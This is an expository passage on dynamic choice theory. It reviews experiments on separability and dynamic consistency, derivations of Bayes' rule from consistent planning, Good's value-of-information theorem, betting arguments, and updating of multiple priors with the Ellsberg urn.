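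In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden gave different groups different versions of the choice and paid real money. They tested four principles because moving from a single choice to a plan involves more than one change. A person may misjudge the odds of a two-stage lottery, or may treat choosing a plan differently from choosing a lottery. The principle people violated was "timing independence", which requires the plan made before the draw to match the choice made after it. Starmer calls this surprising because almost every model of dynamic choice assumes timing independence. The only exception he knew of was a model by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra.

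Using separate groups avoids a circularity. Experimenters often ask each person many questions and pay for one picked at random. The whole session is then one large decision tree, and treating each answer as if its question stood alone already assumes something like separability. But with separate groups, nobody both makes a plan and later faces the choice, so the experiment can compare the proportions making each choice but can't show whether any individual broke a plan.

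### Does surviving a risk affect the next choice?

Cubitt and colleagues tested separability by itself in *Are bygones bygones?*, with 377 people at the University of Nottingham. One group chose between £8 and an 80% chance of £14. The others had to survive a game with eight grey squares on a screen before they could make this choice. Some picked one square, knowing that six of the eight would end the game. Others picked six squares, one after another, knowing that one of the eight would end the game. Either way, the chance of surviving was 25%.

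| Before the choice | People who reached the choice | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52% |

Machina's rule predicts more gambling among the survivors, because their choice is part of a lottery in which they would probably have won nothing. Psychological research on mood suggests they would gamble less, because people who feel lucky may not want to take further risks, and surviving six risks should make them feel luckier than surviving one. The differences in the table were small enough to be due to chance, and their order fits neither prediction.

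This result bears on Machina's rule because most of the subjects violated independence, and the rule predicts no difference only for people who satisfy it. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, while 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. If the survivors had been comparing whole lotteries, as Machina's agent does, closer to 88% of them should have gambled, but only half did. A weaker influence is still possible, because with groups of about 50 the experiment could easily have missed a rise of ten percentage points.

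The subjects also explained their choices in writing. Only four of the 144 who reached the choice mentioned anything in the past. One wrote, "I don't believe I'm lucky enough to get it right twice".

Some evidence points the other way. Thierry Post and colleagues found that the risks contestants took on the television show *Deal or No Deal?* depended on their earlier luck. However, lucky and unlucky contestants face different remaining prizes and offers, so the show never presents the same choice after two different histories. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, tried to bring some of the excitement of such games into the laboratory with accumulator gambles, in which a player stakes the winnings from one bet on the next. Their results conflicted with orthodox theory and cast doubt on how widely earlier findings apply. Even so, *Are bygones bygones?* counts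 this experiment among three that found more evidence against other principles than against separability.

### When one person answers every version

Nebout and Dubois, in *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), gave every problem to each subject to see whether the people who violated independence also violated a principle of dynamic choice, which comparing separate groups cannot show. More than a quarter of subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the three dynamic principles.

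Because there are only two options, a person whose first and last answers agree must have changed their answer an even number of times in between. With three steps, that means never or twice. Some people may satisfy independence only because two violations cancel out, and a researcher who tested only single choices would count them as expected-utility maximisers.

Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Starmer cites several studies in which between a quarter and a third of subjects gave a different answer when they were asked the same question again. Suppose someone with a fixed preference makes random slips often enough to change their answers at that rate, and answers each of the four versions once. Their first and last answers will agree, with at least one different answer in between, 22% to 28% of the time. So the figure of a quarter is weak evidence that people hold preferences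 of this kind.

Their other findings are harder to explain by errors that are equally likely in every choice. The size of the probabilities affected violations of reduction and dynamic consistency, while the size of the prizes affected violations of separability. But *How common is the common-ratio effect?* repeats an argument by Graham Loomes that people make more errors when both chances of winning are small, because the two options then differ little in expected utility.

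Errors of this kind cannot account for the whole common ratio effect at Nottingham. Someone who prefers a sure £8 to the gamble should still choose the corresponding 5% chance of £8 at least half the time, however close the options seem. Since 53% gambled when the £8 was certain, errors could raise the share who gambled to about 76% at most, but the observed share was 88%.

Nebout and Willinger, in *Are Non-Expected Utility individuals really Dynamically Inconsistent?*, classified people who violate expected utility as naive, sophisticated or resolute, according to which principle they broke. Most satisfied dynamic consistency. This seems to conflict with the 1998 experiment, but a minority who change their minds in the same direction would be enough to create a difference between groups.

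Classifying someone as naive, resolute or sophisticated takes more than one choice. Naive and sophisticated choosers differ only in what they do before they reach a node, and expected-utility maximisers can't be classified by their choices, because all three ways of choosing lead them to the same acts. Hey and Lotito took up the problem in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (2009). Georgalos applied the same three categories to investment choices with unknown probabilities in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2016).

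### Bets with unknown odds

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the known odds are better. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It violates the sure-thing principle, so it creates the same conflict between following an earlier plan and considering only the outcomes that are still possible.

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, tested 157 people in Rotterdam. Another participant secretly chose the mix of colours in a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions, and the even cards had the same mix. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even. A correct bet paid €10.

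Betting on red both times wins with 66 of the 200 cards. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins with exactly 67, whatever the mix, because each fewer blue card means one more yellow card. So even someone who dislikes unknown odds should prefer the second pair of bets, since the two unknowns offset each other.

The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even and let everyone choose again. If it was odd, red won with 33 of the 100 remaining cards and blue with an unknown number. A person who dislikes unknown odds and looks only forward will switch from blue to red, which violates dynamic consistency. To test separability, they compared this second choice with an earlier bet on a bag of 100 unnumbered cards that had the same known number of reds. They used that bet and a related one to classify people's attitudes to ambiguity.

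| | Ambiguity-averse (51 people) | Ambiguity-neutral (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Violated dynamic consistency | 47% | 21% |
| Violated separability | 26% | 21% |

Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who started with the hedge, 17 switched to red and only four kept their first choice. Over the whole sample, 66% satisfied dynamic consistency and 73% satisfied separability. The 73% is a lenient count because it includes 17 people who switched between blue and yellow and may have thought those colours equally likely. Counting them as violators would lower it to 62%. Reclassifying them wouldn't affect the comparison among ambiguity-averse subjects, who had all bet on red in the earlier test.

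The subjects did not know they would get to choose again, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have foreseen their change of mind. The test of separability also assumes they thought about the two bags in the same way, although different participants had filled them. The hedge was worth only about five cents more than red on average, so they had little reason to work out why it was better.

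In a similar experiment in 2012, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort asked people to imagine receiving the information. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, Dominiak and his coauthors also found more violations of dynamic consistency than of separability, and 73% of subjects satisfied separability in both experiments. The agreement is reassuring because the experiments also used different methods to identify ambiguity-averse people. One used paid choices, and the other relied partly on what people said about the strength of their preferences.

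### From behaviour to what is rational

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that a realistic model of ambiguity aversion should give up dynamic consistency before separability. This is advice about predicting behaviour, and it does not imply that dynamic consistency is the less rational requirement, because people do not always choose rationally. In the first choice from the numbered bag, 27% of subjects bet on red both times and so passed up a slightly better chance of the same prize, a preference few theorists would call reasonable. Nearly all the ambiguity-averse subjects who satisfied both dynamic consistency and separability did so in this way.

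The evidence for separability is hard to interpret for a different reason. Of the 144 people who explained their choices at Nottingham, 140 did not mention the past. They may have considered it and decided it was irrelevant, or it may never have occurred to them. Only the first possibility would support Raiffa's case. Machina can reply that people who never considered the earlier risk have not rejected his reasons for counting it.

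Experiments are better suited to testing factual claims that the philosophical arguments rely on, such as McClennen's claim that people can be resolute without a precommitment device. The Rotterdam experiment doesn't settle whether he is right, because the 17 people who abandoned the hedge had not resolved to stick to a plan. In a fairer test, people would know about the second choice beforehand and have a reason to resolve on a plan.

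It would also help to know what people choose after they see the conflict. Savage himself made the Allais choices at first, then reconsidered, changed one answer and said he had corrected an error. Other people may not revise their choices as he did. Starmer reports one experiment in which departures from expected utility faded as people gained experience. He also reports one by John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling, which suggests that repetition and group discussion made Allais-type violations more common.

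## Why consistent plans require Bayes' rule, and under what conditions

An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility still needs a rule for revising its probabilities when it learns something. Economists usually justify the standard choice, Bayes' rule, by dynamic consistency. If an agent maximises expected utility both before and after learning, and satisfies dynamic consistency and separability, it must update by Bayes' rule.

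Economists relied on this result for years before *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) gave the first explicit proof for purely subjective probabilities. *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton 1993) had already shown that a dynamically consistent agent must update by Bayes' rule even if it does not maximize expected utility. The agent in that paper satisfies Savage's axioms except for the sure-thing principle. After it learns that an event has occurred, its preferences may depend on what it would have received had the event not occurred, as Machina's rule allows.

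### The derivation

Suppose an agent with prior probabilities P learns that event A has occurred, where P(A) > 0, and adopts new probabilities Q. Its utility function stays the same, so the payoffs below are in units of utility. The two premises are:

- **Separability.** If two acts give the same result in every state in A, the agent is indifferent between them after learning A.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If two acts give the same result in every state outside A, and the agent likes f at least as well as g beforehand, it likes f at least as well as g after learning A.

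For any state outside A, an act that pays 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else has the same payoffs on A as an act that pays 0 everywhere. By separability, the agent is indifferent between the two acts once it has learned A, so it must give that state probability zero. This holds for every state outside A, so Q(A) = 1.

Now take a state s inside A. Let f pay 1 in s and 0 elsewhere, and let g pay a fixed amount x throughout A and 0 outside it. Beforehand, f is worth P(s) and g is worth xP(A). If x = P(s)/P(A), the agent is indifferent. By dynamic consistency, applied in both directions, it is still indifferent after learning A, so

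Q(s) = xQ(A) = P(s)/P(A)

which is Bayes' rule.

Without separability, this form of dynamic consistency would still give Q(s) = xQ(A) in the last step, so the relative probabilities of the states in A would not change. Separability moves all the probability into A.

### Three states with numbers

The oil prospector, who again cares only about dollars, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to his site being dry, wet and soaking. He is about to learn whether it is soaking. If it is not, he can choose between two free contracts. One pays $5,000 if the site is dry, and the other pays $8,000 if it is wet. He gets nothing if the site is soaking.

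Suppose he learns that it is not soaking, which he had given a probability of 0.2. Under Bayes' rule, he divides the other two probabilities by 0.8. He might instead split the 0.2 equally, adding 0.1 to each.

| | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Dry contract | Wet contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| After, by Bayes' rule | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | $3,125 | $3,000 |
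| After, by equal shares | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | $3,000 | $3,200 |

Before updating, he plans to take the dry contract. Bayes' rule multiplies the value of both contracts by 1.25, so their ranking doesn't change and he keeps to his plan. If he instead divides the ruled-out probability equally among the remaining possibilities, the wet contract looks better and he abandons the plan.

One choice is not enough to single out Bayes' rule. The prospector would keep to this plan with any probability of a dry hole above 8/13, or about 0.615. The derivation works because the same new probabilities must preserve his plans for every possible pair of contracts. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, state this requirement separately. Their first condition is only that the act the agent chose from the feasible set remain best among the feasible acts that give the same results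 outside A. Their second is that the updated preferences not vary with the feasible set. For expected-utility preferences, only Bayes' rule meets both conditions.

### The best plan is the Bayesian's plan

The reverse also holds, as in the prospector's original tree, where the best decisions after each test result together formed the best plan. In *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, Brown (1976) used the same fact to compare update rules.

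Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several events, E₁, E₂ and so on, and will then act. Let a* be the action a Bayesian chooses after learning E, and let b be the action recommended by some other update rule. By definition, a* has the higher expected utility given E, or at least an equal one:

Σ over s in E of P(s | E) u(a*, s) ≥ Σ over s in E of P(s | E) u(b, s)

Multiplying both sides by P(E) turns each P(s | E) into P(s). Adding the inequalities for all possible pieces of evidence then gives the expected utility of each complete plan under the prior. The Bayesian's plan is therefore at least as good as the plan any other rule produces.

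The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents Brown's argument as a choice among update rules. Conditionalization always has the highest prior expected utility, and in some problems it is the only rule that does. In the example with the two contracts, the Bayesian plan has an expected value of $2,500 before the evidence arrives, compared with $2,400 for the equal-shares plan.

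Brown evaluates update rules from the start of the tree and shows that the prospector should want his later self to use Bayes' rule. But if the prospector has already switched to equal shares, he thinks the wet contract is better by $200, and the prior comparison no longer reflects his opinion. Criticising him at that point requires the further premise that his later preferences should match his plan, which is again dynamic consistency.

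### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. Without the information, the agent must choose one action for every case. With it, the agent can choose separately for each piece of evidence:

without: the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(E) × EU(a | E)

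with: Σ P(E) × (the largest value, over all actions a, of EU(a | E))

The agent can always ignore the evidence and take the same action in every case, so the second quantity cannot be smaller than the first. It is larger unless one action is best whatever the agent learns.

The table shows where the gain comes from in the seismic test example. It lists how much each result contributes to the expected value of drilling, in thousands of dollars, if the test is free.

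| Test result | Drill without looking | Best decision after looking |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | −12.5 | 0 (don't drill) |
| Open | 11.5 | 11.5 (drill) |
| Closed | 21.0 | 21.0 (drill) |
| Total | 20.0 | 32.5 |

The test is worth $12,500, so he was willing to pay the actual price of $10,000. All of its value comes from the result that would stop him drilling. A test that could report only whether the structure was open would be worth nothing, because he would drill either way, since drilling would be worth 11.5 if the structure was open and 8.5 if it was not. A test that revealed exactly how much oil the site held would raise the total to 55, so he should never pay more than $35,000 for any test.

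Good's theorem is about expected value, so evidence can still mislead in a particular case. There is an 11% chance that the test will show no structure at a site that contains oil, and the prospector will then give up a profit. He should still want the test because, by his own probabilities, he can expect it to save him more in losses than it costs him in profits.

An agent that uses a different update rule may have reason to avoid free information. Suppose the prospector can choose between the two contracts now or wait until he learns whether the site is soaking. If he chooses now, he takes the dry contract, worth $2,500. If he waits and updates by equal shares, he will take the wet contract, which he now values at $2,400. If he foresees this, he will pay up to $100 not to find out. The economist Galanis lists four attractive properties of expected utility: a positive value of information,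 dynamic consistency, separability and Bayesian updating. Other preferences do not in general have all four.

### The betting argument

The philosopher David Lewis devised another argument for Bayes' rule, which Paul Teller published in 1973. If a bookmaker knows that an agent will update in some other way, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit at the agent's expense, using only bets the agent considers fair when it accepts them.

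Suppose the bookmaker knows that the prospector updates by equal shares. Before the prospector learns whether the site is soaking, the bookmaker sells him two bets:

- For $6,250, a bet that pays $10,000 if the site is dry, with a full refund if it is soaking. This is fair by the prior, because his probability of a dry site given that it is not soaking is 0.625.
- For $200, a bet that pays $250 if the site is not soaking. This is fair because he gives that event a probability of 0.8.

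If the site is not soaking, the prospector's probability of a dry hole becomes 0.6. The bookmaker then offers him $6,000 for a bet that pays $10,000 if the site is dry, and the prospector considers this fair too.

| Prospector's gain or loss | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 bet on dry, bought for $6,250 | +$3,750 | −$6,250 | $0 (refund) |
| $250 bet on not soaking, bought for $200 | +$50 | +$50 | −$200 |
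| $10,000 bet on dry, sold later for $6,000 | −$4,000 | +$6,000 | no bet |
| Total | −$200 | −$200 | −$200 |

He loses $200 whatever the site contains. If his new probability had been above 0.625, the bookmaker could have reversed the bets.

A Bayesian would not accept a series of bets that loses money in every state. Each bet that a Bayesian accepts has an expected value of at least zero given what it knows at the time. By the algebra in Brown's argument, the whole series then has an expected value of at least zero under the prior. A series that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so the agent would have to reject at least one of the bets.

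An agent that foresees its own updating can also avoid losing money to the bookmaker. If the prospector knows that he will sell the bet for $6,000, he can refuse to buy it for $6,250. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model an agent of this kind, who gives too much weight to prior beliefs or to new data and takes this into account when making plans. But the same foresight leads the prospector to pay $100 to avoid learning about his site, much as the sophisticated agent at Raiffa's urn pays to remove an option.

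The bookmaker also has to know the agent's update rule before the evidence arrives. An agent that waits for the evidence before deciding how to respond to it gives the bookmaker no rule to exploit. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen denied that rationality requires an agent to plan how it will update.

The betting argument also fails to rule out some random rules. Suppose that after learning that the site is not soaking, the prospector tosses a coin and sets his probability of a dry hole at 0.6 on heads and 0.65 on tails. These average 0.625, so he bets exactly like a Bayesian who thinks the coin carries information about the site, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from him. Brown's argument still counts against this rule if one averages over the coin toss. The prospector would take the wet contract on heads and the dry contract on tails, a plan worth $2,450 beforehand instead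 of $2,500. Brown's argument therefore excludes more rules than the betting argument does.

### Bayesian about the wrong process

A dynamically consistent agent can be badly mistaken about what its evidence means. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) consider an agent that receives a signal about some unknown fact. The agent maximises expected utility before and after the signal, and its later preferences depend only on which signal it received, so the setup assumes separability. They give a short proof that if the agent is also dynamically consistent, its updating follows Bayes' rule for some signal process. This is the process the agent believes in, which may differ from the real one.

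Suppose a surveyor tells the prospector that a new test gives a good result at 80% of sites with oil and 20% of dry sites. The prospector thinks there is a 50% chance of oil. After a good result, Bayes' rule with the surveyor's rates gives 80%, but the prospector settles on 70%. He may believe that the true rates are 70% and 30%, in which case 70% is the correct Bayesian answer, though an observer who trusts the surveyor might conclude that he underreacts to evidence. He can carry out all his plans on this basis, so we cannot tell from his dynamic consistency whether he or the surveyor is right about the test.

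Noor and Yang also ask what distinguishes distrust from a failure to follow Bayes' rule. They suppose that the agent puts weight τ on the process it was told about, σ, and the remaining weight on an alternative, ρ. It then updates by Bayes' rule on the mixture:

perceived process = τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

The prospector might put a weight of 2/3 on the surveyor's account and 1/3 on the "test" being only a coin toss. With those weights, the test would give a good result 70% of the time if there is oil and 30% if there isn't, which explains his answer.

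This kind of distrust makes rare signals less convincing. For an agent that fully trusts σ, only the ratio between a signal's probabilities in different states matters. A result that occurs at 8% of sites with oil and 2% of dry sites should therefore be as convincing as one that occurs at 80% and 20%. The distrustful prospector thinks the rarer result is more likely to have come from the coin. The mixture gives that result probabilities of 22% and 18%, so his probability of oil rises only to 55%. Noor and Yang prove that if an agent violates this ratio property but satisfies their other axioms for Bayesian updating, it must be using such a mixture. The non-Bayesian rules they compare all satisfy the ratio property, so researchers can distinguish those rules from distrust by varying how rare a signal is.

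Some procedures that statisticians call Bayesian have no interpretation of this kind. In "generalized Bayes", the analyst chooses a loss that measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data, then multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets how strongly the data count. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that this agrees with Bayes' rule for some model of the data only if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data under the hypothesis, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data.

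In their example, an analyst estimates the spread σ of measurements y using the loss Σy²/2σ². A larger σ always reduces this loss, so the data can only shift weight towards larger spreads. The loss based on a normal distribution has an extra term, n log σ for n measurements, which penalises large spreads. McAlinn and Takanashi argue that without this term, the result is a rule for choosing estimates and should not be read as a set of beliefs.

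### Weaker axioms

Economists have also weakened the premises of the derivation to describe people who do not follow Bayes' rule. In *Conservative Updating*, Kovach (2021) considers someone who prefers coal to alternative energy but thinks alternative energy would be better if climate change were occurring. When she learns of the scientific consensus that it is occurring, dynamic consistency requires her to switch, but she may still prefer coal if she does not fully believe the news. Kovach allows this inconsistency because the news conflicts with her initial preference. If she had preferred alternative energy from the start, the same news could not turn her towards coal.

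For expected-utility maximisers, this weaker axiom implies that the new probabilities are a mixture of the old ones and the Bayesian ones:

Q(s) = δP(s) + (1 − δ)P(s | A)

The weight δ can differ from one event to another. If it is larger for evidence against what the agent already believes, the agent shows confirmation bias.

With δ = 0.5, the prospector who learns that his site is not soaking assigns probabilities of 0.5625 to dry, 0.3375 to wet and 0.1 to soaking. The ratio of dry to wet is still five to three, so he keeps to his plan for the two contracts. But he violates separability, because he would still pay up to $1,000 for a contract that pays $10,000 if the site is soaking. In Kovach's account, conservative updating also violates dynamic consistency, because his version of that condition compares acts that differ outside A as well.

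A Bayesian could arrive at the same numbers by doubting the source. Suppose a geologist tells the prospector that the site is not soaking, and he thinks she says this about every site that is not soaking and about four in nine sites that are. If he applies Bayes' rule to the event "the geologist says it is not soaking", he gets 0.5625, 0.3375 and 0.1. This seems a better way to represent reasonable doubt about a source, because the agent can include the doubt in its plans from the start.

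Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, keep separability and weaken dynamic consistency instead. Their agent adopts the probability distribution closest to its prior, by its own measure of distance, among those that give A probability one. One family of distance measures, related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, yields Bayes' rule. Straight-line distance yields the equal-shares rule, which changes the relative probabilities of dry and wet and so makes the prospector abandon his plan.

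Inertial updating also covers events to which the agent gave probability zero. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero for these events, and the derivation has to exclude them for the same reason that Hammond's does. A closest distribution can still exist. In one version, the agent applies Bayes' rule to its original prior whenever it can, and to a backup prior after an event of probability zero.

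Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, addresses the same gap differently, by considering "implausible" events, which have zero prior probability but can sometimes still affect the agent's initial choices. He proves that his theory is the smallest departure from expected utility that lets an observer identify what the agent would believe after such an event. Hammond's infinitesimal probabilities served a similar purpose.

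### What the proofs assume

Besides an unchanging utility function and evidence with positive prior probability, the arguments for Bayes' rule rely on four conditions.

- **One prior.** The agent has a single probability for each state. The derivation uses this when it sets x equal to P(s)/P(A).
- **Evidence that partitions the states.** In each state, exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence is true, and the agent learns it with certainty. The sums in Brown's and Good's arguments then count every state exactly once.
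- **Perfect memory and knowledge of one's place in the tree.** At each decision node, the agent knows which node it has reached and remembers its prior, its evidence and its earlier choices. It can then identify the part of the plan that its present choice affects.
- **Independence between branches.** The probabilities of the states, and the payoffs in one branch, do not depend on what the agent would do in another. Changing the choice at one node therefore changes only one term in the value of the plan.

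## Updating a set of probabilities

An agent with little information may be unable to settle on the single prior that the arguments for Bayes' rule require. Economists often give such an agent a set of priors, containing every probability distribution it considers reasonable, and assume that it judges each act by whichever prior makes that act look worst:

value of f = the smallest value, over all priors P in the set, of Σ P(s)u(f(s))

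Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for worst-case expected utility, or "maxmin", in 1989. The rule accounts for a well-known pattern of choices that no single prior can explain, but it leads the agent to abandon its plans.

### The Ellsberg urn

In Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose winning a bet has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. The agent considers every mix of black and yellow possible, so each of its priors gives red probability 1/3, black some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b.

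| The bet pays on | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to black but prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". These ambiguity-averse preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two comparisons differ only in what a yellow ball pays.

Now suppose somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins. If not, the agent chooses between betting on red and betting on black. Before the draw, the plan to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning and the plan to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, so the agent plans to bet on black.

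When the agent learns "not yellow", it applies Bayes' rule to each of its priors. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), where b is the prior probability of black. This ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, to 1, if it has no black ones. The lowest probability of winning is now 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent switches to red.

The yellow payment had offset the risk of betting on black, because an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones. At the start, the agent applies the same prior to the whole tree. The prior with no black balls also makes yellow as likely as possible, so it does not lower the value of the plan to bet on black. Once the agent stops counting the yellow payment, that prior becomes the worst case. Brown's proof for a single prior relied on the value of a plan being a sum whose terms the agent could maximise separately.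 This fails with several priors, because the worst case of a sum does not always equal the sum of the worst cases.

Changing the update rule does not solve the problem if the agent still looks only forward. Such an agent must make the same choice in both trees, as with Raiffa's urn, but someone with the Ellsberg preferences would choose red if yellow pays nothing and black if yellow pays the prize. Hanany and Klibanoff conclude that no theory in which the agent solves the tree from the end can produce both choices.

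A different updating rule may only move the reversal to the other tree. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, compares "maximum likelihood" updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the evidence its highest probability, with updating every prior. If the evidence is "not yellow", maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior with no yellow balls. The agent then gives black a probability of 2/3 and bets on it in both trees. That was its plan when yellow pays the prize, but it had planned to bet on red when yellow pays nothing.

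Kovach's own rule is a compromise that keeps a prior if it assigned the evidence at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability any prior assigned. With this urn, the agent bets on red in both trees if ρ is below one half and on black in both if ρ is above one half. Kovach considers such reversals reasonable, since an agent may learn from the evidence which priors to trust.

### Rectangular sets

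Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 to restrict the sets of priors instead. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, state their result for an agent that will learn which of two events, E₁ or E₂, has occurred. The agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability exactly when its set consists of all the distributions

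P = αP₁ + (1 − α)P₂

where α is any probability that some prior gives to E₁, P₁ is any prior updated on E₁, and P₂ is any prior updated on E₂. Such a set is "rectangular" because the three parts vary independently, as length and width do in a rectangle. The worst case of a plan is then made up of the worst cases at each node, and the agent can solve the tree from the end.

The agent's set for the Ellsberg urn is not rectangular. Let t be the probability of "not yellow" and p the probability of red given "not yellow". Both range from 1/3 to 1, but their product tp is the probability of red, which is 1/3 under every prior. A rectangular set must include every combination of t and p. If both are 1/3, the urn has 10 red balls, 20 black and 60 yellow. If both are 1, all 90 balls are red.

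| The bet pays on | Worst case, original set | Worst case, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

With the rectangular set, the agent plans to bet on red whatever yellow pays, and it still wants to after learning that the ball is not yellow. But it stays consistent by ignoring that 30 of the balls are red, and it no longer has the Ellsberg preferences that the set of priors was supposed to represent.

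Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, give a more troubling comparison. A bet on red alone wins with 30 balls, and a bet on "black or yellow" wins with 60. The agent knows both numbers, and the second bet is more likely to win under all its original priors. With the rectangular set, the worst-case probabilities of winning are 1/9 and 0, so the agent takes the first bet. Bastianello and colleagues accept this result, arguing that an announcement about yellow adds ambiguity to bets that had none. This seems a serious drawback of requiring consistency, since the agent gives up a known 2/3 chance of the prize for a known 1/3 chance.

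They defend the enlargement as a way to combine expert opinions. Suppose a government follows its climate scientists when they agree and otherwise judges each policy by the view of whichever scientist is most pessimistic about it. Enlarging the set adds imaginary experts to the panel. Each one uses one real expert's probabilities for the evidence, but draws conclusions from each piece of evidence as other real experts would. The new panel has the same range of opinion as the original about how likely the evidence is, and the same range after each piece of evidence arrives. Bastianello and colleagues prove that it is the largest panel with these properties. But if all the real experts give a scenario a probability of 1/3, as they do for low climate sensitivity in the example, some imaginary experts will give it a different probability.

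Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn about. If the agent at the urn were going to learn whether the ball was red, its original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and the rest can be divided between black and yellow in any way. An agent therefore needs to know what it will learn about before it can choose a suitable set, and if the announcement will be about something else, it may need a different set.

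Savochkin and colleagues looked for a similar condition in the "smooth" model of ambiguity. An agent in this model applies a curved function to the expected utility under each prior and averages the results, rather than taking the worst prior. They found that when the function represents a dislike of ambiguity, the agent can satisfy both principles in fewer cases. It can do so if there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, or none about what follows either event. Otherwise the function must be exponential, and the priors must meet a further condition.

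### Updating according to the plan

An agent can keep the Ellsberg preferences and still follow its plans if it gives up separability. In Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, the agent chooses which priors to keep so that the act it planned remains best. It updates those priors by Bayes' rule and discards the rest.

In the urn example, when yellow pays the prize, the agent can keep only the priors with at least 30 black balls. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1/2, so a bet on black has at least a 1/2 chance of winning, while a bet on red is guaranteed only a 1/3 chance. When yellow pays nothing, the agent can keep the priors with at most 30 black balls, and it bets on red as planned.

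The prior with exactly 30 black balls belongs to both groups. An agent that kept only this prior would be indifferent after "not yellow", so it would have no reason to abandon either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show why this does not work in general by adding a third option, a sure 0.6 after "not yellow". At the start, this option is worse than the planned bet in both trees, since it guarantees 0.6 rather than 2/3 when yellow pays, and 0.2 rather than 1/3 when yellow does not. After the announcement, the agent will stick with black only if its probability of red is at most 0.4, and with red only if that probability is at least 0.6. No set of updated priors meets both conditions.

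The agent's beliefs after learning "not yellow" therefore depend on what yellow would have paid and on an option that the agent never takes. The updated set is thus hard to regard as an opinion about the urn. Hanany and Klibanoff compare their approach to Machina's rule, under which unrealised branches also affect later choices. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extended the approach to other models, including the smooth ambiguity model. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) supplied algorithms for computing the updated sets.

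The infra-Bayesian update rule of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel also keeps account of unrealised branches, but it doesn't discard priors to protect the plan. It attaches to each prior a number that records what the agent expected, under that prior, from the branch that did not occur. If yellow pays the prize, this number is 2/3 − b. After "not yellow", the agent compares

black: the smallest value of b + (2/3 − b), which is 2/3

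red: the smallest value of 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3

and bets on black as planned. Rescaling the values after the update does not change their order. The rule requires the agent to remember what the other branch would have paid, and if that branch contained a decision, to know what it would have done there.

### Planning around the reversal

A sophisticated agent keeps separability, updates every prior and predicts that it will change its mind. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives the agent at the urn a safe alternative that it can choose only before the announcement. The alternative pays 0.5 if the ball is red or black and the same as the bets if the ball is yellow.

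| | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Wait, then bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Safe alternative | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The agent knows that it will bet on red if it waits, so it waits when yellow pays nothing and otherwise takes the safe alternative. When it takes the safe alternative, it accepts a guarantee of 1/2, although another plan in the tree guarantees 2/3.

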